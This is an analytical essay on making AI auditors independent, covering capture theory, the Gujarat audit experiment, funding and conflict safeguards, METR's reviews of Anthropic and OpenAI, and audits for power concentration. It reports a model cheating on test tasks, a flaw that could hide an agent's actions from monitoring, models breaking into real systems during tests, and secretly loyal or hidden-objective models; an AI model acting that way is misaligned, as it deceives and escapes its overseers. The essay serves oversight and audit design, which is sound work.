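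Stigler's explanation was that a few people gain a lot while many people each lose a little. Quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 each. Hardly anyone studies oil policy to save $25, but a refinery with millions at stake will pay lobbyists and help elect friendly politicians. Stigler thought that preaching to regulators was pointless, and that reformers had to change the regulators' political support and reward them on a basis "unrelated to their services" to the industry.

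Regulators also know things that legislators don't, and Laffont and Tirole showed in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988, published in a journal in 1991) how regulators can profit from keeping quiet. In their model, a company knows whether its costs are low, Congress doesn't, and an agency sometimes finds out. If the agency tells Congress that costs are low, the company gets less money. The company will therefore reward the agency for silence, occasionally with cash but more often with the prospect of a job, friendly relations or freedom from public criticism.

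Such payments are inefficient, partly because they are legally risky. Suppose silence is worth *B* to the company, and each dollar of benefit to the agency costs the company *k* dollars. The agency can then get at most *B*/*k* for keeping quiet, so it will tell the truth only if

reward for reporting ≥ *B*/*k*

If silence is worth $10 million and *k* is 2, the reward must be at least $5 million. A government can pay more for unwelcome findings, raise *k* by making side payments harder, or reduce *B*. Laffont and Tirole emphasise reducing *B*, which Congress can do by making the company's income depend less on what the agency reports. In their model, however, this also gives the company less reason to cut costs.

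They also found that opposing interest groups don't necessarily cancel each other out. In one version of the model, environmentalists also want the company's costs to stay hidden, because a poorly informed Congress orders less production, which reduces pollution. (This can change if Congress can shut the company down.) So an auditor can't protect itself just by putting an industry representative and a critic on its board. A developer and a defence ministry that buys its models might disagree about the price but both want to keep the models' capabilities unpublished.

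### When a false report pays

Suppose an auditor finds a dangerous flaw in a client's model. An honest report carries a 50% chance of losing the client, who is worth $2 million in future profit, so it costs the auditor $1 million on average. A false report carries a 10% chance of discovery and a $5 million penalty, so it costs $0.5 million on average, and an auditor who cares only about money will lie. Changing who chooses the auditor can make the honest report less expensive than the false one, even if the penalty stays the same.

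| Situation | Expected cost of an honest bad report | Expected cost of a false good report | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company chooses its auditor | $1 million | $0.5 million | Lying |
| An outside body assigns auditors at random | 0 | $0.5 million | Honesty |
| The company chooses, but checks catch one false report in four | $1 million | $1.25 million | Honesty |
| Random assignment, but the company secretly offers $0.6 million | $0.6 million | $0.5 million | Lying |

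A penalty of more than $10 million would also work, but only if the auditor could pay it. An audit firm with $3 million in assets can pay at most $3 million, so its expected penalty is at most $0.3 million. For small auditors, which include most AI evaluators, better checks are therefore more useful than larger fines.

Companies can also get false reassurance without anyone lying. Suppose five competent auditors each independently have a 20% chance of missing a flaw in a company's system. If the company asks all five for a preliminary opinion, there is a 67% chance that at least one will miss the flaw, and the company can then hire that auditor. With a single randomly assigned auditor, the chance of a miss is 20%. Penalties for dishonesty can't fix this, because all five auditors are honest.

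An AI auditor can lose access to models as well as fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on frontier developers, points out that developers take part voluntarily and that evaluators need their cooperation to see future models. Even a non-profit that charges nothing could therefore be reluctant to publish a harsh report.

### How to show capture

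An accusation that an auditor or regulator has been captured is easy to make but hard to prove. The Harvard scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define regulatory capture as regulation repeatedly turned from the public interest towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). An accuser therefore has to establish what the public interest required, that decisions departed from it in the industry's favour, and that the industry brought this about.

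To identify the public interest, Carpenter suggests in ProMarket looking at what the relevant statutes were meant to achieve. He also treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong. Causation is harder to establish, and Carpenter and Moss (2014) note in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that generations of researchers have mostly offered correlations. A regulator may often agree with an industry because the regulator is captured or because the industry is often right.

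Auditors can be easier to test than regulators. If a law sets a numerical limit, someone can repeat an auditor's measurements and compare auditors that companies chose with those they didn't.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, did this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and the factories chose and paid the auditors. Among other safeguards, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the state could decertify dishonest auditors. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

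The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

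Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as you'd expect if they were inventing numbers to avoid attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

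The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't chosen them, so the improvement didn't come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system about six months after the last audits, mostly because of lower water pollution and reductions at the dirtiest plants. The difference shrinks to about 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. These results fit the idea that better audits helped where plants had reason to fear the regulator's response. The regulator rarely imposed its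 harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, on plants slightly over the limit, but often did so when pollution was more than ten times the limit.

Random assignment, the pool, the higher flat fee and the repeat readings were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus started a year later, and reported pollution jumped at that point, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But this evidence is weaker, because the bonus was introduced for all the plants under the new system at the same time.

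Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the Gujarat system depend on each other. If a pool pays auditors but factories still choose them, factories can shop for a lenient one. If auditors are paid more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the money without auditing any better. If auditors are assigned at random but nobody checks their work, factories can bribe them. Anyone copying the system should therefore copy all of it, at least at first. The old system already limited how long an auditor could keep a client, and that wasn't enough.

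AI audits would be harder to check than pollution audits. A second laboratory can sample the same pipe and compare the result with the same legal limit, but two good AI auditors might run different tests on a model and honestly disagree. Repeat checks would work best on narrower questions, such as whether a second team gets the same score on the same test. The Gujarat experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the people doing the checks might have started to collude with the auditors.

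### Three failures

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and exaggerating its profits. Brundage and colleagues report that it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen was sometimes checking work it had helped to design. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit. The act also required a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to choose the auditor, and it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors.

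After Enron, the rule was that auditors shouldn't check their own work and that someone should check the auditors. But companies still pay their auditors, and inspectors at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board have repeatedly complained of box-ticking. The board isn't secure either. In May 2025 the House voted to abolish it and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, although the Senate dropped the idea.

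Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Until about 1970, investors paid for the ratings. The agencies then began charging the borrowers, perhaps because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks selling bundles of mortgages could approach several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. Regulations made high ratings valuable even to investors who doubted them. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official US inquiry into the crisis.

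In 2008 the main rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for their reviews upfront, so they would be paid even if they lost the contract. Their pay for a review no longer depended on a good result, but they still had a reason to please clients who might hire them again. In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign agencies to securities, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors. The final law only required a study of the idea, and the regulator never adopted it. The ratings failure suggests that a law requiring a certificate should also control who chooses the certifier, since otherwise it creates a market for lenient certifiers.

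Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. European law required a private certifier to approve its quality controls, and PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German firm. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the evidence. It also didn't test the implants or examine the purchase records. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, when hundreds of thousands of women already had the implants.

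TÜV Rheinland was a victim of the deception too. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or inspect business records, although they had to act on signs of trouble. A Paris appeal court still found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The EU has since required unannounced visits at least once every five years. Making these visits compulsory matters because a certifier that chose to be more suspicious than its rivals would have been more expensive and harder to work with.

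### Who gains influence from paying

A company could pay an auditor's whole bill without gaining much influence if someone else chose the auditor, fixed the fee and guaranteed the contract for several years. But if the company chose the auditor, it could look for a lenient one even if someone else paid.

Brundage and colleagues say that AI evaluators currently rely on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. They list several alternatives but endorse none, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works. They wanted to see progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, before the industry gets used to developers paying for their own audits.

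| Who pays | Who gains influence | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The auditee | The company's managers | The company shops for a lenient auditor |
| A pooled levy on developers | Whoever runs the pool | Fees are too low, or the largest developers control the pool |
| An insurer | The insurer | The audit ignores harms that the policy doesn't cover |
| The state | Officials who control the budget | Auditors overlook what the government wants to hide |
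| Philanthropy | A few donors | The money stops, or the donors own shares in AI companies |

**A pooled levy** is closest to the Gujarat system and wouldn't have to be large. A 0.1% levy on developers with combined revenue of $100 billion a year would raise $100 million annually. For comparison, Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's annual funding at £66 million and the staff of METR, a leading non-profit evaluator, at no more than about 50.

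A pool can still fail if the people who run it pay auditors too little. A central body appoints the auditors for most English councils and sets the fees. After years of low fees and a shortage of auditors, only about 1% of councils and similar bodies had their 2022–23 audits finished on time. In Gujarat the fee was based on the estimated cost of the work, which seems better than taking the lowest bid.

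**Insurers** have a good reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million has no financial reason to distinguish a $500 million accident from a $50 billion one. It also has little reason to look for a secret loyalty, since a coup would not lead to insurance claims. And if developers can choose among insurers, they may choose one that hires undemanding auditors. Insurance seems better suited to ordinary accidents than to power concentration.

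**State funding** can provide a steady income and legal powers, but it is a poor choice for auditing models that the government uses. If a president wanted military AI systems to be loyal to him, his officials could cut the budget of the auditor looking for that loyalty. States can also underfund audits and leave companies to do the checks themselves. Before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Boeing was certifying 96% of the plane's parts itself, according to Brundage and colleagues.

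**Philanthropy** can pay for work that no company or government wants. It is useful for starting an auditor and for paying critics to check audits that others funded. But an auditor funded only by philanthropy depends on a few people, and some of the most likely donors made their money in AI.

For frontier developers, the best arrangement is probably a levy fixed by law for several years, with an outside body assigning the auditors and setting the fees. Philanthropists could pay for separate repeat checks that whoever controlled the levy couldn't control. There is no direct evidence that this would work for AI, so it would make sense to try it with a few audits first.

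### Conflicts that remain

Auditors can have reasons to please a company even if it doesn't choose or pay them. Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards, most of them borrowed from finance.

**Revenue caps** limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. In other fields the benchmark is typically 10% or 15%. But an auditor that works only for frontier developers needs at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay under 15%, and there may not be that many. With five clients paying $2 million each, it would need about $3.3 million of other income to meet the 15% cap. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher cap.

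A cap should also apply to the office or team that does the audit. Enron's $52 million in fees was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so Andersen would have easily met a 10% cap. Losing the account would have hurt the Houston partners who handled it much more than the firm as a whole.

Owning shares in a developer can undo the benefits of random assignment. Suppose an auditor owns $3 million of shares and expects an honest report to cut the share price by a fifth. Honesty would cost her $600,000, more than the $500,000 expected penalty for lying in the earlier example. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit, and would require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. They don't propose a complete ban because many people who understand frontier models used to work for the developers and still own shares.

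Former employees of a private company often can't sell their shares quickly. Former Anthropic employees have less of an excuse for keeping theirs, at least once any restrictions on sales expire, because the company went public in November 2026. Index funds are a harder case because they may hold shares in many AI companies, but a small indirect holding gives an auditor little reason to lie.

**Bans on selling other services** stop an auditor from advising a developer on its safety procedures and then assessing those same procedures. They also prevent a developer from rewarding a favorable audit with a consulting contract. The ban should cover the auditor's parent company and affiliates, or the consulting will move to them. A small AI evaluator may find the ban expensive, because developers are the obvious customers for its advice, so audit fees should be high enough to support it without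 consulting income.

**Cooling-off periods** make people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Sarbanes–Oxley generally requires a one-year gap before a member of an audit team takes a top financial job at the client. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, this raises *k* by making a future job a less convenient bribe. Waiting periods should apply in both directions, since an auditor who recently worked at the company may be reluctant to criticise former colleagues or decisions she helped to make.

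Waiting periods would also help when staff move between auditors and the bodies that inspect them. The accounting firm KPMG hired staff from the US audit oversight board and used confidential information from them about which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Repeat checks are much less useful if the auditor knows in advance which audits will be checked.

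Long waiting periods before developers' former employees can work as auditors can shrink an already small pool of experts. If a year away from frontier models leaves someone badly out of date, a two-year ban may keep good people out of auditing altogether. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees of developers work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions while someone else leads the audit. The lead auditor should sign the findings so that it's clear who is responsible.

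Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to introduce now. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has a standard that requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. Readers can then give less weight to a report from an evaluator with a conflict, but disclosure doesn't improve the report itself.

### Who decides which auditors qualify

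Random assignment gives new power to whoever keeps the list of qualified auditors. A developer that can't choose its auditor might try to keep strict ones off the list. A government might do the same, or add a firm it controls. Established auditors would also have a reason to make qualification difficult, because each would get more assignments if there were fewer competitors. Stigler expected any occupation with enough political power to try to restrict entry.

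Published criteria, written reasons for each rejection and a right of appeal would make this harder. The body that keeps the list should be separate from the one that assigns the audits. A developer should be able to object to an auditor with a conflict of interest, such as one that also works for a rival, but should have to give reasons. Assignments should probably last several years, because an auditor needs time to understand a frontier developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms for financial auditors for the same reason.

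While audits remain voluntary, no one can impose these arrangements on a developer, because a company that dislikes its assigned auditor can refuse the audit. Until a law requires audits, evaluators may have to choose between a company-selected audit and no audit. A company-selected audit can still find real problems, but its report should state who chose the auditor, who paid, and whether the company had approached other auditors first.

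## What access, duties and supervision AI auditors need

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. No American law required this, and Anthropic could have chosen a different evaluator or none.

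### How outside assessment works at the end of 2026

Only a few organisations assess frontier developers from the inside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and says the company is talking to others, including Hugging Face. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, have worked inside OpenAI. Government institutes in the United States and Britain test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most other evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user.

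CNA reports that Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact passages, but the evaluators can challenge the redactions in public. METR is in the top tier and has similar publication rights, and Anthropic can't veto its findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices.

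METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its assessments. Developers have given it free access and tokens (the units in which they measure AI use), which METR also uses for its own research and engineering, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR couldn't do this work if Anthropic took back the laptops it provided.

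OpenAI has set tighter terms. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated on test tasks more often than any public model METR had run with the same software. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post that reported this. In July and August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its AI agents, and the researchers found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

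METR also published two quite different assessments of Anthropic that autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal document. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), published two weeks later, drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff.

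| METR's work in 2026 | What it could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its raw reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| OpenAI's monitoring, July–August | Internal code, documents and some staff | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't disclose the redactions |
| Anthropic's misalignment argument, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
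| Anthropic's research speed, November | Internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose that it had |
| Team inside Anthropic, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |

All five count as independent assessment, but readers should trust them to different degrees. Auditors should state the terms at the top of their reports, as METR now does.

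AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum terms for access, transparency and independence, and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. It is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes it can look for an evaluator who doesn't follow it. Its value depends on how many respected evaluators refuse to work on worse terms, so they face much the same coordination problem as the American law firms did.

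### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer provides. The level depends on how much the auditor sees and how much it still has to accept without checking. The lower levels mainly guard against honest mistakes, and the highest should also rule out serious deception by the company.

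Suppose a developer says that it monitors everything its staff do with an unreleased model. The hypothetical steps below show how an audit of that claim might change from one level to the next.

At AAL-1, the auditor reads the company's description of the monitoring, tests the model, asks questions and looks at some logs the company has selected. She can spot a weak argument or a badly designed monitor, but she has to trust that the description is accurate and the logs are typical.

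At AAL-2, the auditor gets more non-public information and looks at the company as a whole. She interviews the engineers who run the monitor, reads the minutes of the meeting that approved it, and chooses her own sample of logs. She no longer needs to trust the company's summary, but she still assumes that the logs are complete and that her interviewees haven't agreed on a false story.

At AAL-3 the auditor would test more of those assumptions herself. She might compare the logs with records of the company's chip usage to check for missing sessions. At AAL-4 she would have to be able to catch senior managers who had forged the logs or were running a second copy of the model in another building.

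Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice. They recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. They count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. For a similar review of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) received an internal review, answers to about two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report. The team that moved into Anthropic's offices in October probably comes closer to AAL-2.

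The level describes an audit on the day it was done. Developers keep changing their models and monitoring, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to expire when one of those assumptions stops being true. For instance, an auditor who approved the monitoring of 200 users might write that the finding expires if the company connects a new group of agents or exempts anyone from monitoring.

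### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developer didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined whether "low" was justified for the models Anthropic had in July.

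METR's reviewers had access only to the internal version of the report. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced its new terms for evaluators, and it kept the right to veto the review. Anthropic made no redactions. After feedback from the company, METR changed some wording and clarified its methodology but kept its conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Their agreement is much less reassuring for that reason, since it will hold only until the models improve. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

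The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Careful readers could still have learned a lot from the public version. In it, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Readers could also have noticed gaps in the argument, and outsiders could test the released models. But readers could only have guessed how well the monitoring worked, and they would probably have overestimated it. Access changed METR's view of the safeguards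 much more than its view of the overall risk.

The veto is still of some concern, even though Anthropic didn't use it. Readers never see the reviews that companies block, so if companies blocked the harsh ones, the published ones would make the industry look safer than it is. An evaluator who expects a veto may also soften a draft before the company asks, though Jurkovic and colleagues evidently didn't soften theirs much.

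METR had far better access for November's assessment, but publication was a bigger problem. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. That worry is reasonable, but a company could use it to justify hiding almost anything about its research. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for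 automated research.

Assessments can also change what a company does before anyone publishes anything. In July Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it found a fourth in August only because it was assembling transcripts to share with METR and came across a batch the scan had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

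### What an audit for power concentration would check

All of these assessments were mostly about accidents and misbehaving models. In such audits, the company's leaders usually want to know about the flaw, even if they would rather not publish it. When the audit is for power concentration, the leaders may be the people under suspicion, and they also decide what the auditor sees. The lower assurance levels take the company's statements on trust, which is a much bigger weakness in this kind of audit.

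Existing frameworks hardly cover concentration of power. Brundage and colleagues list four kinds of risk for auditors to examine: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Sabotage of a model falls under information security, but an auditor could cover the whole list without checking whether the chief executive has a private version of the best model. In one section of the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. That section is the natural place to discuss a model's secret loyalty, but judging by the table of contents, it takes up a page at most, while the section on covert capabilities runs to about nine.

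Longview Philanthropy has listed measures that would make secret loyalties easier to detect or harder to plant, including auditable records of training, controls on who can reach a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and transparency about computing use. Combined with the other routes to power concentration, they suggest an audit like this:

| What to check | Evidence the auditor needs | Possible in late 2026? |
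|---|---|---|
| Who can use the strongest unreleased models, and with which safeguards off | Permission lists, use by account, interviews | Yes, with employee-like access |
| Who can change or override the rules on internal use | Policies, approvals, past exceptions | Yes, with employee-like access |
| Whether monitoring covers everyone, including executives | Logs, compared with computing use | Partly, since nobody can yet prove that logs are complete |
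| Whether a model has a secret loyalty | Weights, training data and records, tests | Partly, since tests can find a loyalty but can't rule one out |
| Whether the model in use is the one the auditor tested | A fingerprint of the weights | Yes for a stored file, not reliably for a model on someone else's servers |
| What a government does with the model | Contracts and customer logs | Mostly no |

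**Access to unreleased models** is the easiest to check and perhaps the most neglected. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR learned Anthropic staff were using models that outsiders couldn't, which METR called Models 2, 3 and 4. Users of the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These self-reports are rough, but they suggest that a small group could gain a large advantage by keeping such a model to itself. An auditor could ask for the list of users every month and check whether it was shrinking and who remained on it.

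An auditor looking for abuses of power should start with the accounts that are exempt from monitoring, and ask who exempted them. Suppose 400 accounts can use an unreleased model, and 12 of them, belonging to senior executives, are exempt from automated monitoring. An auditor looking for accidents might accept this, because 97% of accounts are covered. But suppose also that 50 of last year's million sessions involved someone planning an abuse of power. An auditor who read sessions at random would have to read about 58,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50. If all 50 came from the exempt accounts, which had 5,000 sessions between them, she would have the same chance after reading about 300 of those sessions at random.

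Auditors can also check internal rules today, using documents and interviews. An auditor would ask whether one person alone can approve a training run, switch off a safeguard or change the instructions on whom a model should obey. She would also look for cases where someone senior asked for an exception and a colleague refused. If nobody has ever refused, she should ask to interview the people whose job is to refuse such requests.

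Secret loyalties are much harder to detect. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model as a customer would, failed. This is good evidence for giving auditors deep access, but weaker evidence that deep access is enough, because the teams knew there was something to find and a skilled conspirator would try harder to hide it than Anthropic did.

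Training records help because they may show how a loyalty got into the model. An auditor could check that someone other than the author approved each dataset, and look into any training run that used more computing power than its paperwork accounts for. These checks would catch a careless insider, but a determined one could hide the loyalty in data that looks harmless, and the people keeping the records might be involved. When there are hundreds of millions of records, the auditor will have to search them with AI. She should use a model from a different developer, because a disloyal model would be a poor judge of its own training.

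A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a model's weights. Changing even one weight gives a completely different code. If the auditor lodges the code with an independent registry, a ministry that receives the model can check that nobody has altered the weights since the audit. A matching code doesn't show that the audited model was free of problems, and it doesn't cover the instructions and software around the model, which can change its behaviour a great deal.

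**Government use** of AI is the biggest gap in what auditors can see. Customers reasonably expect privacy, so Anthropic doesn't share their data with METR, and under many government contracts it has no records to share. So even the best-placed auditor in 2026 could see how a developer's own staff use a model but not how a president's staff do. Auditing government use requires a separate auditor with legal access to the government's own logs, such as an inspector general or a legislative committee with technical staff.

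### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. Large developers have to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, say how far they involved outside evaluators. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths, injuries and property damage, so it isn't clear that a chief executive who secretly kept the best model for himself would have to report anything.

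New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature brought it closer to California's law. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It doesn't require an outside audit either, though an office with its own staff could learn to evaluate audits done by others.

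Some bills would instead reward developers for being certified by independent verification organisations. California's SB 813, which stalled in the state senate in 2025, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, points out in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that the access an evaluator gets shapes its whole method. The legal protection would bring in many developers without compelling any of them. But it would also make a certificate valuable however poor the audit behind it, as high credit ratings were before 2008, so a state that adopts this design should itself assign verifiers to developers.

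The European Union comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent external evaluators to assess the most capable models. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, but Meta refused. A developer that signs can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it advertises for qualified evaluators and finds none. Developers choose their own evaluators, and Tech Policy Press notes that many evaluators are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. The code is also vague about how much access evaluators need. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's underlying duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, so it is too early to judge the rules by their results.

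The United States has no comparable federal law. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. It would also let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Such a law would stop a developer from ending an assessment it dislikes, which no voluntary contract can do.

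The proposal comes from Anthropic, which the law would regulate, and Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture". Critics can also point to an earlier draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the executive branch to block a model. Mowshowitz, who discusses the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, did not think the draft was clearly better than no bill. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular. Calvin's objection and Amodei's reply could both be correct. Two useful tests of any federal bill are whether it lets states keep stricter audit rules and whether it lets Anthropic choose its own evaluators.

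### Duties to publish, and protection for those who do

An auditor with deep access will learn things it shouldn't publish, such as a way to steal a model's weights, and things the company would merely prefer to hide. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

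Someone still has to decide which redactions are legitimate. METR's right to question them in public helps, though readers can't judge a dispute about a passage they haven't seen. A law could send such disputes to a third party with permission to read everything, perhaps a retired judge with a technical adviser, and require a decision within ten working days. It could also set a date by which the auditor has to publish, since a company can suppress a finding by taking four months to review it. When the company's leaders are under suspicion, the auditor should be able to report directly to the independent directors or a regulator without telling the leaders first.

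Developers can punish an evaluator without breaking any law, by not renewing its access. Under American financial law, when a listed company dismisses its auditor, or the auditor resigns, the company has to announce it within four business days and disclose any serious disagreements with the auditor. The former auditor then writes a public letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule would suit AI evaluators, and a developer could accept it by contract before any law requires it.

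Employees who talk to auditors need protection too. CNA reports that METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, because an engineer is unlikely to describe a broken safeguard in front of her manager. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't clearly cover an outside auditor's staff. Without such protection, many people speak out only after they have left, as David Robinson did. Mowshowitz recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, then resigned to warn that the company's safety culture was inadequate. An auditor who could have interviewed him privately a few months earlier might have learned the same things while Robinson could still fix them.

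Protection for auditors needs limits. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours only for good-faith auditors who follow established practices, so that a careless auditor who leaks a model can't claim immunity.

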